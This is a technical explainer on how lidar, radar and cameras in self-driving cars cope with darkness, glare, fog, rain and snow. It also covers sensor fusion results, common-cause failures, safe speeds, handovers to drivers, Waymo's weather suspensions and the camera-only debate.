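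A lidar measures distance precisely, since a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by only 15 centimetres. But its picture is much coarser than a camera's. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) gives a resolution of 0.2° for a typical lidar without spinning parts. At 100 metres, that puts about 7 points on the pedestrian who covered 340 pixels in the imaginary camera. Seven points are too few to tell a person from a post, but they show that something solid is there, which 340 noisy pixels may not.

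Dark clothing weakens the lidar's signal too. The returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectance and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a surface reflecting 10% of its light at 200 metres can therefore detect one reflecting 5% at about 140. That is still well beyond the 90 metres at which the imaginary camera lost the pedestrian in its headlights. (Many black fabrics also reflect more infrared than visible light.)

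Most automotive radars transmit chirps, radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 100 metres away is 20 megahertz below the signal being transmitted. Comparing the echoes of successive chirps gives the object's closing speed, to within about 0.1 metres per second in the radars that Srivastav and Mandal list.

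The table shows what each sensor still delivers when the camera struggles.

| Condition | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Full range, with less noise than by day | Full range |
| Oncoming headlights | Almost unaffected | Unaffected |
| Low sun | Loses beams that point close to the sun | Unaffected |
| Tunnel entrance or exit | Distances on both sides of it | Distances and speeds, with some false echoes |
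| Fast turn | No blur within a pulse, but a full scan takes about 0.1 seconds | Closing speeds, with coarse directions |
| Pulsing LED signal | The housing, but not the colour | No colour |
| Dense fog | A few tens of metres, with false returns | Nearly full range |
| Heavy rain | Some loss, with false returns from drops | Some loss |
| Dust or spray | The cloud, but little behind it | Almost unaffected |
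| Dirt on the sensor's cover | Blind patches | A weaker signal |

The dust entries are based on earlier research that *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reviews. Traffic lights are the clearest gap, because neither lidar nor radar can detect a signal's colour when the camera can't.

### Lidar in sunlight

Sunlight contains the lidar's wavelength too. *A trillion frames per second* (2018) describes daylight experiments in which filters 1 to 10 nanometres wide blocked most of it. At 905 nanometres, a common lidar wavelength, a 10-nanometre filter lets through about 1% of the sun's power. The remaining sunlight arrives at random times, as *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection Using a Low-Cost Flash LiDAR* (2026) assumes in its noise model. The laser's photons return together, so a photon-counting lidar divides time into short slots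 and looks for a peak in the counts.

Suppose the laser's reflection puts 50 photons in one slot. At night the noise is about 7 photons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 7.1. If sunlight adds an average of 100 photons to every slot, the noise rises to about 12 and the ratio falls to 4.1. According to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025), light is the main source of noise in lidars that use silicon photomultipliers, a common type of detector, so these lidars should benefit most from darkness.

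Averaging neighbouring pixels in a lidar depth image reduces noise but loses detail. *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) shows a depth image taken in 100,000 lux, about the brightness of full sun, and another taken in 130,000 lux at half the resolution in each direction. The coarser image is noticeably less noisy despite the stronger light.

Detectors sensitive enough to register single photons have a further problem, which *Photon-Flooded Single-Photon 3D Cameras* (2019) calls pile-up. After detecting one photon, such a detector can't respond to another for a short time, so a sunlight photon that arrives first can hide the laser's reflection. If the detector can register only one photon per laser pulse, and on average one sunlight photon arrives before the reflection, the detector is still free to register the reflection in only 37% of pulses.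 Dimming all the incoming light can then improve the measurement, even though it also dims the reflection.

A low sun ahead is one of the worst cases for a camera but probably a fairly mild one for lidar. The sun is half a degree wide, so at 0.2° resolution it covers only about half a dozen beams, though a dirty cover would spread the light to more. A pedestrian in front of the sun is lit from behind, so the side facing the car reflects little direct sunlight into the lidar.

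### Fog, rain and snow

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. The share of light that gets through a distance d of uniform fog is exp(−αd), where α depends on the visibility V. Visibility is the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the sky falls to a chosen threshold. With a 5% threshold, α is about 3/V. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2% threshold, which makes α about 3.9/V.

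In daylight, an object's contrast in a camera image shrinks by the same factor, as in *FogDrive*'s simulated fog. A lidar's light has to cross the fog twice, so the share that survives is exp(−2αd). With α = 3/V and a visibility of 50 metres:

| Distance | Contrast left for the camera | Lidar light left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |
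| 60 m | 3% | 0.07% |

With the 2% threshold, the figures at 40 metres fall to about 4% and 0.2%.

A camera's loss of contrast can't be compared directly with a lidar's loss of light, because a lidar can detect a very weak reflection if nothing else returns at the same moment. But the lidar loses too much light for sensitivity alone to compensate. If it can just detect a surface 200 metres away in clear air, its range for that surface in this fog would be about 31 metres. In dense fog by day, a camera may therefore see further than lidar. At night the camera loses this advantage, because the headlights' light also has to travel out and back, and the camera can't use timing to separate the pedestrian's reflection from the fog's.

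Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard formula that gives a loss of about 1.8 dB per kilometre when visibility is 50 metres. At that rate, fog removes about 3% of the signal over the 80-metre round trip to an object 40 metres away.

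Weihmayr and colleagues also placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres in an indoor test hall with artificial rain and fog. Fog degraded lidar far more than radar. The heaviest rain, 98 millimetres per hour, unexpectedly increased the number of echoes radar recorded near the dummy at distances up to 15 metres. Some of these echoes may come from the rain, so more echoes don't always mean a better view.

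Published figures for rain seem to conflict on which sensor loses more signal. Srivastav and Mandal calculate a slightly larger loss for radar, while *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives 10 dB per kilometre for radar and 35 for lidar in heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour. The difference probably comes from the assumed visibility. The 35 dB figure applies when visibility is below 500 metres, but the rain formula in Weihmayr and colleagues' paper gives lidar a loss of about 9 dB per kilometre at the same rainfall, which corresponds to visibility of nearly 2 kilometres. Both rates in the 2021 paper are low compared with those in dense fog. For an object 100 metres away, 10 dB per kilometre removes 37% of the signal on the round trip, and 35 dB per kilometre removes 80%.

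Fog also reflects some of the laser light straight back. Most lidars keep only the two or three strongest peaks in each beam's signal, so bright fog close to the sensor can displace a weaker reflection from a car behind it. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar that saves the whole signal to measure how often this happens. Its 7,527 frames show parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away behind machine-made fog. The table shows how often the vehicle's reflection was among the strongest peaks.

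| Object's signal compared with clear air | Among the two strongest peaks | Among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40 to 70% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

In the worst fog, a lidar that keeps three peaks per beam would discard the object's reflection in nearly two thirds of the beams that hit it. As with raw camera data, better processing might recover some of what the sensor recorded. It can't recover everything, because some reflections left no visible peak, and the researchers labelled those beams using the object's known position. They have not yet published results for any recovery method, and the fog was artificial and patchy.

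### Radar's coarse picture

Radar's main weakness is its poor sense of direction. An antenna can't focus waves into an arbitrarily narrow beam, and the width of the beam in radians is roughly:

beam width = wavelength / antenna width

Radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so a 10-centimetre antenna produces a beam about 2.2° wide. At 100 metres, the beam is about 4 metres across, which is wider than a typical traffic lane. A pedestrian and a parked van at the same distance can merge into one echo. The radar can still separate them if the pedestrian is moving or is slightly nearer or farther than the van.

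Closing speed is much less useful for picking out stationary objects. From a moving car, a stopped vehicle, a bridge and a guard rail all seem to approach at nearly the car's own speed. At 60 mph, the closing speeds of a stopped car straight ahead and a guard rail 5° to the side differ by only 0.1 metres per second, about the limit of what the radar can resolve. Many driver-assistance systems have therefore ignored some stationary echoes to avoid braking for every bridge and metal sign. A pedestrian walking towards the car is easier to separate from the background than one standing still. Walking across the road adds almost nothing to a pedestrian's closing speed, though their swinging legs produce a faint pattern in the radar signal.

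Radar can also detect objects that aren't there. Walls and guard rails reflect radar waves like mirrors, so an echo may bounce off one on its way back and arrive late, from the wrong direction. The radar then shows a ghost vehicle behind the wall. Reflections can also help, because radio waves can bounce under a lorry and reveal the car in front of it. Srivastav and Mandal write that radar can detect partly hidden road users up to a few seconds before cameras or lidar do.

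Software usually reduces the radar's data to a list of strong echoes before passing it to a neural network. A common method keeps an echo only if it exceeds the average signal around it by a set amount. Near a large metal van, that average may be so high that the method discards a pedestrian's weak echo. Keeping all the data would avoid this, but one frame from an older radar already has about 32 million values.

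Imaging radar has more antennas than older types and measures height as well as distance, speed and horizontal angle, so engineers often call it 4D radar. Software combines every transmitter with every receiver, so 3 transmitters and 4 receivers act like a row of 12 antennas. Srivastav and Mandal give imaging radar a resolution of 1° horizontally and vertically, compared with 1.5 to 4° horizontally and no height measurement for older types. At 100 metres, 1° spans 1.7 metres. A sign 5 metres above the road is nearly 3° above its surface at that distance, so the radar can tell it from a stopped car. A metal plate lying on the road is still hard to tell from a low obstacle, and the radar's resolution is five times coarser than lidar's in each direction.

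### Combining the sensors

Adding a sensor often makes a network perform worse, even though the network could in principle learn to ignore the new data. For example, three camera-and-lidar systems in *UP-Fuse* lost accuracy at night.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, studied this with K-Radar, a Korean dataset recorded with cameras, lidar and imaging radar. They sorted its 58 drives by whether snow, rain or fog had blocked none of the camera image (21 drives), part of it (28) or all of it (9). They added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF. The table gives average precision for detecting cars in a bird's-eye view.

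| System | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Adding the camera without weighting improved scores when its image was clear but lowered them by as much as 13.4 points when it was blocked. In the weighted version, the network estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the least reliable parts to a fifth. This removed nearly all of the loss and gave the best scores on partly blocked images.

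Park and colleagues taught the network which parts of an image to trust by labelling whole drives as clean or blocked. When it had to learn this from detection results alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. The test covered only cars, in a strip about 13 metres wide and 72 metres long, so the scores don't measure how well the network detects pedestrians.

Adding radar to lidar doesn't always improve detection either. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear-weather recordings from real lorries and tested them in fog. Lidar alone scored 17.7 in clear or overcast weather and 25.8 in fog. Simply adding radar lowered the scores to 17.4 and 24.5. The scores rose to 21.2 and 33.8 when the network also used radar's speed measurements to focus on moving objects and combined several radar frames. The radar data contained useful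 information that the simpler network didn't learn to use.

The same researchers found a much larger benefit in simulation, where cars also shared their sensor data. In sparse traffic, the lidar-only system's score fell from 69.5 in clear weather to 36.0 in fog, while the score with radar and the attention method fell only from 74.8 to 64.9. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, since the simulation degraded the lidar and camera data but not the radar data. Leaving the radar data unchanged is reasonable for fog, but it omits real radar problems such as ghost echoes.

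Even a network with several sensors can perform much worse when some of its data are bad. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, added artificial dirt, gaps and noise to nuScenes data. In their tests, the score of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, fell from 56.6 to 48.6.

### Weather or something else?

The lidar scores in the lorry test were higher in fog, but the fog itself can't have raised them. Yazgan and colleagues explain that the foggy recordings came only from motorways, where fewer objects are hidden behind others. On K-Radar, L4DR also scored higher in fog (89.7) than in normal weather (76.8).

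In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) looked for the cause of a similar puzzle in snow. They tested five lidar detectors on two winter datasets, sorting the frames by how many lidar points came from falling snow. Accuracy rose as the snow got heavier. Filtering out the snowflakes improved accuracy on the snowier dataset by an average of 6.7%, so the flakes did interfere, but accuracy still rose with heavier snow.

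The frames with heavier snowfall also had more lidar points on each car. In the snowier dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.82, while the cars' average distance showed no significant trend. Yang and Bos think snow lying on the cars made them larger and scattered the laser light more evenly, whereas smooth paint reflects much of it away like a mirror. They also suggest that the detectors counted nearby snowflakes as part of the car.

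The study doesn't show that snow is good for lidar in general, because it covered only cars, and a pedestrian doesn't collect a thick layer of snow. But its results do make scores sorted by weather hard to trust unless researchers compare the same objects at the same distances, whether those scores suggest that a sensor copes well with bad weather or that it fails.

### When two sensors miss the same thing

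Suppose each of two sensors misses one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in a million, so the second sensor adds three nines of reliability. But one condition can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If p is each sensor's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause, then:

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Misses with a common cause | How often both sensors miss |
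|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

If common causes account for 5% of each sensor's misses, they account for 98% of the cases where both sensors miss. If each sensor becomes ten times as reliable but that 5% share doesn't change, the pair becomes only ten times as reliable, instead of a hundred times. A third sensor adds almost nothing if the same causes disable it.

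Misses can also coincide without a direct common cause. Suppose each sensor misses one hazard in ten in dense fog and none in other weather, and 1% of hazards occur in dense fog. Each sensor then misses one hazard in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both sensors miss the same hazard in one case in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

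*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that errors are still roughly independent because fog affects each sensor differently. A camera might miss an object, while lidar might detect one that isn't there. Ikeda and colleagues' results weaken that argument for lidar, since the fog also made it miss real objects. The argument works better for a camera and radar, and Possenti and colleagues consider independence reasonable when the sun blinds a camera but radar keeps measuring distance.

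Assuming that sensors fail independently may be less reasonable for some faults inside the car. A software fault can delay or freeze data before the sensors' results are combined. A misaligned sensor can place an object in the wrong position while appearing to work normally. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may both fail to separate a stationary object from its background, even though they measure in quite different ways. The neural networks that interpret sensor data can also make correlated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that independence can't be assumed even between networks that use different data, though it did not test different types of sensor.

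A car can keep its sensors more independent by processing them separately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely without the other. But separate channels can miss a hazard that combined data would reveal. In the imaginary camera, the pedestrian 100 metres away in the headlights had a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.7, below the 5 needed for reliable detection. Combining that signal with one from a second sensor with the same ratio and independent noise would raise the ratio to 5.2.

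The share of misses that have a common cause also matters for proving that a car is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* estimates that checking a whole sensing system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. If two sensors failed independently, and each hour counted as one trial, each could miss a hazard about once in 32,000 hours and both would miss one together only about once in a billion. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a miss would be enough to show that each sensor meets its rate. But if 5% of the misses had a common cause, the pair would fail about once in 630,000 hours, roughly 1,600 times too often, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem.

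Developers therefore need to count objects that several sensors miss at once, but ordinary datasets can leave these out. In the lorry recordings that Yazgan and colleagues used, the labels included only objects with at least one lidar or radar point, so a car that both sensors missed completely would not have counted as a miss.

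## Can the car slow down or stop when it cannot see?

A pedestrian whom every sensor misses at 100 metres may be easy to detect at 40, and a car going slowly enough can stop within that distance. Slowing down can therefore make up for some of what the camera fails to record, provided the car can detect when it needs to do so.

### How slow is slow enough?

A car's stopping distance is:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

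Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the car travels 15 metres during the delay and 64 metres while braking, or 79 metres in all. If the car first detects an obstacle 50 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 20 metres per second (45 mph).

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a detection distance d:

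v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

For 50 metres, that is about 23 m/s on a dry road and 18 m/s on a wet one, where braking might reach only 4 m/s². The table gives the same calculation for other distances, including three from the imaginary camera using only headlights, and assumes braking of 2 m/s² on packed snow.

| What limits the view | Detection distance | Dry | Wet | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
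| Darkness, pedestrian 10% darker than the background | 90 m | 72 mph | 56 mph | 40 mph |
| The same, with haze from an oncoming headlight | 60 m | 57 mph | 45 mph | 32 mph |
| The same haze, pedestrian only 5% darker | 50 m | 52 mph | 40 mph | 29 mph |
| Very dense fog | 25 m | 35 mph | 27 mph | 20 mph |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a fairly small reduction in speed can make up for a larger loss of detection distance. On a dry road, if the detection distance falls by a third, from 90 metres to 60, the car needs to slow down by only a fifth to be able to stop within it.

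The distance in the formula must be the distance at which the car can detect the least visible thing it has to stop for. Cameras can detect tail lights and reflective signs from much further away than a person in a dark coat, so a car that used them to judge how far it can see would drive too fast. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is already in the road. If a child could run out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car needs to drive more slowly, however clear the view is.

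### How a car notices that it can't see

The simplest way to detect degradation is to use image statistics, such as the share of saturated pixels, the average brightness and the sharpness of edges. Neural networks can also learn to detect it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the one Aher tested gave undamaged clips an average health score of 0.38 and damaged ones 0.28, a small gap on which to base an alarm. It also gave moderately darkened clips a higher score than the originals. In artificial low light, the score rose from 0.43 at the mildest strength to 0.46 at the middle one, then fell to 0.17 at the strongest.

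Dirt is easier to find because it stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. Tesla has added an alert for residue on the inside of the windscreen, according to Tessie's copy of the release notes, *Version 2026.4.5*.

A car can also monitor how confident its detection network is, and low confidence is a useful warning. But high confidence is only weak evidence that the network is right, since a model can be overconfident, as Qwen was under glare in Mammen and colleagues' test.

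A car with several kinds of sensor can check whether they disagree. If lidar detects something solid 60 metres ahead but the camera network detects no obstacle in the lane, the car can slow down before it determines which is right. A camera-only system can compare cameras with overlapping views, or each frame with the one before, but low sun may dazzle all the forward cameras at once.

Little is public about Tesla's own method. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA named two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asked how many fog, glare and dust examples Tesla used to train and test each one, how often each was right, and where Tesla set the threshold. The questions suggest that both are trained classifiers that raise an alarm when a score crosses that threshold.

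None of these checks fully solves the hardest case, in which the camera has missed something and the rest of the image looks normal. An empty road at night and the same road with a person in a black coat can produce nearly identical readings. The car therefore has to estimate how far away it would have detected a person. A car with a detailed map could estimate this distance by noting how far away it first detects each mapped sign. This would work quite well in fog, but in darkness it would overestimate the distance because signs reflect headlights so strongly.

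### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of every 1,000. A detector flags 95% of those minutes and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If engineers raise the threshold so that only 0.1% of the good minutes trigger an alarm, the false alarms fall to about 100. But if the detector then catches only 70% of the bad minutes, it misses 30 of them instead of 5.

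Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, since a shadow or a splash passes quickly. But a car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 30 metres for each extra second it waits. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real cases. In some of the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the alert came too late or never came.

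The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. A needless stop on a motorway is dangerous, and a driver who hears a needless chime every day will learn to ignore it. Slowing by 5 mph does very little harm even if the alarm is false. A car that slows gradually as its estimate of how well it can see drops can therefore act on weak evidence, and chime or stop only when the evidence is strong.

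### Slowing down in practice

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes cars that reduce speed, acceleration and braking force when they detect less grip. Each car also shares its weather readings with the rest of the fleet in that city, which can warn other cars about a slippery street before they reach it. Waymo gives no speeds, and the rule it describes concerns grip, which a car can measure through its wheels more easily than it can measure visibility.

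Tesla has changed its approach several times. Cappo's *Tesla Autopilot Will Now Limit Top Speed When Driving Through Inclement Weather* reported that an earlier version of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, capped the car's top speed when visibility was low. With FSD version 14, released in 2025, Tesla removed the driver's own maximum-speed setting and introduced five "speed profiles", from Sloth to Mad Max. In August 2026, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had no plans to bring the setting back. Tessie's copy of the release notes lists the driver's profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic as the factors that determine speed. It doesn't list visibility, though FSD may still take account of it.

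Version 15 began to reach drivers in November 2026. *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (新浪网 (Sina), 2026) reports that Tesla's release notes promise more natural speed control in school zones and bad weather. That is the only documented change to how the latest software sets its speed in poor conditions, and Tesla gives no rule or figures for it. "More natural" could mean that FSD drives slower in fog, or that it slows down less than before. Tesla also claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, but this can't settle the question because, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, the company gives no baseline.

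### Handing over to a human

A driver-assistance system can ask the driver to take over, but people need time to look up, understand the scene and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Many of these experiments put drivers in an emergency, which makes people react faster.

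In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 people in a simulator take over at their own pace at 70 mph. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that after taking the wheel, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily again.

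At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, which is more than its whole stopping distance, and 183 metres in 6.1 seconds. A handover can't prevent a collision with something the car detects 50 metres away, so the car has to request one before visibility gets that bad. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² for six seconds while the driver prepares to take over, it slows to 18 metres per second, from which it can stop within 50 metres on a wet road.

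FSD drivers should react faster than people in these studies, because they must watch the road throughout. Tesla also monitors the driver more strictly when the cameras can't see well, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.45.6*. This is sensible, but it works only if the car detects that its cameras can't see well. Tesla's public statements have sometimes undermined this effort to keep drivers attentive. In an exchange that NHTSA quotes, an owner who had been on the phone for some time asked whether FSD 14.2.1 allowed texting at the wheel. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Even an attentive driver may be unable to help in low sun, as the Arizona crash showed.

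### Pulling over or staying off the road

A driverless car has no human driver to take over. Under European Union rules, it must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop, when it reaches the edge of its operating limits, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. A regulator must approve those limits, including the ones for weather. In the United States, companies largely set the limits themselves. Waymo says its cars come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate.

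One car pulled over at the kerb is a small nuisance, but fog covers a whole district, and every car in the fleet may reach its limit within minutes. In 2023 several Waymo cars pulled over in heavy San Francisco fog and held up traffic, according to the Denver Gazette (2025). Operators can avoid this by suspending the service before conditions get too bad. Waymo did so, with varying amounts of foresight, at least four times in the year to November 2026:

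| Date | Where | What prompted the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | A flash flood warning |
| May 2026 | Five cities, including Atlanta and Houston | An empty car drove onto a flooded road |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars got stuck at flooded streets |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecasts of storms and very high tides |

The first entry comes from KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The May suspension followed a recall of 3,791 vehicles over software that might not stop for flooded lanes, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. On 18 November the cars caused traffic jams before Waymo stopped the service, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco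 Bay Area* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it paused service "proactively" five days later, ahead of the storm.

Flooding was the main concern each time, and it differs from poor visibility because a camera can record a flooded street clearly without showing how deep the water is. The suspensions still show that an operator will give up days of revenue when it doesn't trust its cars in certain weather.

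Snow has kept Waymo off the road for longer. In 2025 its director of product management told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated its cars to drive in snow without a driver, and a spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the cars would pause when it snowed for the immediate future. Waymo has since opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, but has not said whether its cars will drive in snow there.

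### Paying with lost service

The car can therefore fail less often even if the camera has reached its error floor. In the earlier example, the system failed 98 times in the easy 98% of its driving and 200 times in the hard 2%. If the operator refuses to drive in the hard conditions, the car gives up 2% of its miles and failures per mile fall by two thirds. Driving those miles at two thirds of the normal speed instead would add only about 1% to total driving time, but it would prevent fewer failures.

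Staying off the road means giving up much more business when the conditions are common. About a quarter of travel happens after dark. If half of a car's fatal crashes happened then, as with human drivers, a robotaxi company that closed at night would give up a quarter of its miles to cut its death rate per mile by a third. It would also lose many of its best customers, since people leaving bars need a ride more than most. Staying off the road can therefore replace years of engineering for heavy fog or dust, but for ordinary darkness the car still has to see better or drive more slowly.

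Parking the fleet in a storm also moves some of the risk elsewhere. A passenger who can't get a robotaxi may drive instead, and may drive worse in those conditions than the robotaxi would have. The company's crash record improves either way. A fair comparison with human drivers should leave out the human miles driven while the fleet was parked.

### Sudden glare and stopped cars

Slowing down helps only if the car has time to do it. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel at 30 metres per second into low sun, and its detection distance suddenly drops to 50 metres. Braking hard to the safe speed of 23 metres per second takes about 1.5 seconds and 41 metres. Braking gently, to avoid being hit from behind by a driver who is also dazzled, takes about 4 seconds and 106 metres. Until the car has slowed to the safe speed, it is going too fast to stop for an obstacle it has just detected.

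Glare may not matter much on a straight road, because the car's cameras showed a moment ago that the lane was empty. At a tunnel exit or after a sharp bend, the glare comes just as the car reaches a stretch of road its cameras haven't yet seen. The car can predict the sun's position from the date, time and map, so it could slow down before the exit. It can't predict a cloud of dust or an oncoming driver's full beam in the same way.

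Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. At 30 metres per second, a human driver who can see 50 metres in fog and takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 45 metres before braking. If a driverless car has stopped in that lane, the driver will hit it at almost full speed. A stationary car can be dangerous even without fog. In *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Lambert (2026) reported a fatal crash in Florida in which a Model 3 had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 with one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems on. State troopers could not say why it had stopped, and no evidence links the crash to poor visibility. On a motorway without a hard shoulder, a car that can still see a little may do better to continue slowly to an exit with its hazard lights on.

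## Are cameras alone enough?

A carmaker's choice of sensors partly determines how often its cars have to slow down or stay parked. Tesla chose cameras, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". He thinks the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it (New India Abroad, 2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, disagrees. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

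### Driving by sight

Musk argues that people drive with only vision and intelligence, so a car should be able to do the same. Nedelea, in *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving* (2024), objects that cameras don't perceive depth as eyes do. This matters less at driving distances. Two eyes 6.5 centimetres apart see a point 100 metres away from directions that differ by only 0.04°, so people judge such distances largely from size, perspective and motion, which a camera also records.

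The table compares the eye with car cameras, using rounded textbook values for the eye.

| | Human eye | Car camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic range without time to adapt | Very roughly 80 dB | 74 dB (imaginary camera), 120 to 140 dB (newer sensors) |
| Finest detail | 1/60 of a degree, only at the centre of gaze | 1/35 of a degree across the image (imaginary camera) |
| Lens opening at night | About 6 mm | 1.5 mm (f/4 lens, 3-micrometre pixels) |
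| Share of photons it registers | Perhaps one in ten | About half or more |

The eye's wider opening collects 16 times as much light as the camera's, but the eye uses a smaller share of it, so its advantage is only about threefold. An f/2 lens on the camera would eliminate that advantage. Newer sensors have a much wider dynamic range than the eye. Waymo (2026) says its latest cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while facing high beams directly, though it gives no figure.

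A driver can also lower the visor, put on sunglasses or lean sideways until the mirror hides the sun, which a fixed camera can't do. But a very low sun is hard to block. In the Arizona crash, the sun was about 2° above the horizon. On a visor 40 centimetres from the eyes, 2° spans 1.4 centimetres, so lowering the visor enough to hide the sun can easily hide the road ahead too.

Human drivers also prove only that sight is enough to drive as safely as they do, and about half of their fatal crashes happen in the dark. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts human drivers as a "proof of existence" and considers cameras reasonable for matching them or for assisting a driver. But he says that for a driverless car meant to be far safer than people, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

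That is a claim about an error floor, and neither of Waymo's published scaling studies tested it with cameras alone.

Whether the claim matters depends on how safe the car is meant to be. Suppose a camera-only car prevented 90% of human drivers' fatal crashes in daylight but only 50% in the dark. If those crashes were split evenly between daylight and dark, the car would prevent 70% overall. If every American car did as well, about 25,000 fewer people would die each year. But the camera-only car would still have three times as many fatal crashes as one that prevented 90% in all conditions. Matching human drivers may be a sensible minimum for allowing a car on the road, but it is a poor reason to leave out a sensor that could prevent many of the remaining deaths.

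### Inattention and bad judgement

Another argument for cameras is that most crashes come from inattention and bad judgement, not poor eyesight. Tesla's campaign page *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* attributes more than 94% of serious crashes to human error, including impairment, distraction and fatigue.

The number matches a federal crash survey that NHTSA (2015) summarised. Investigators assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes to drivers, 2% to vehicles and 2% to the environment, which includes weather and slick roads. Recognition errors, which include inattention, distraction and inadequate surveillance, made up 41% of the drivers' errors. Bad decisions made up 33%, and poor control of the car made up 11%.

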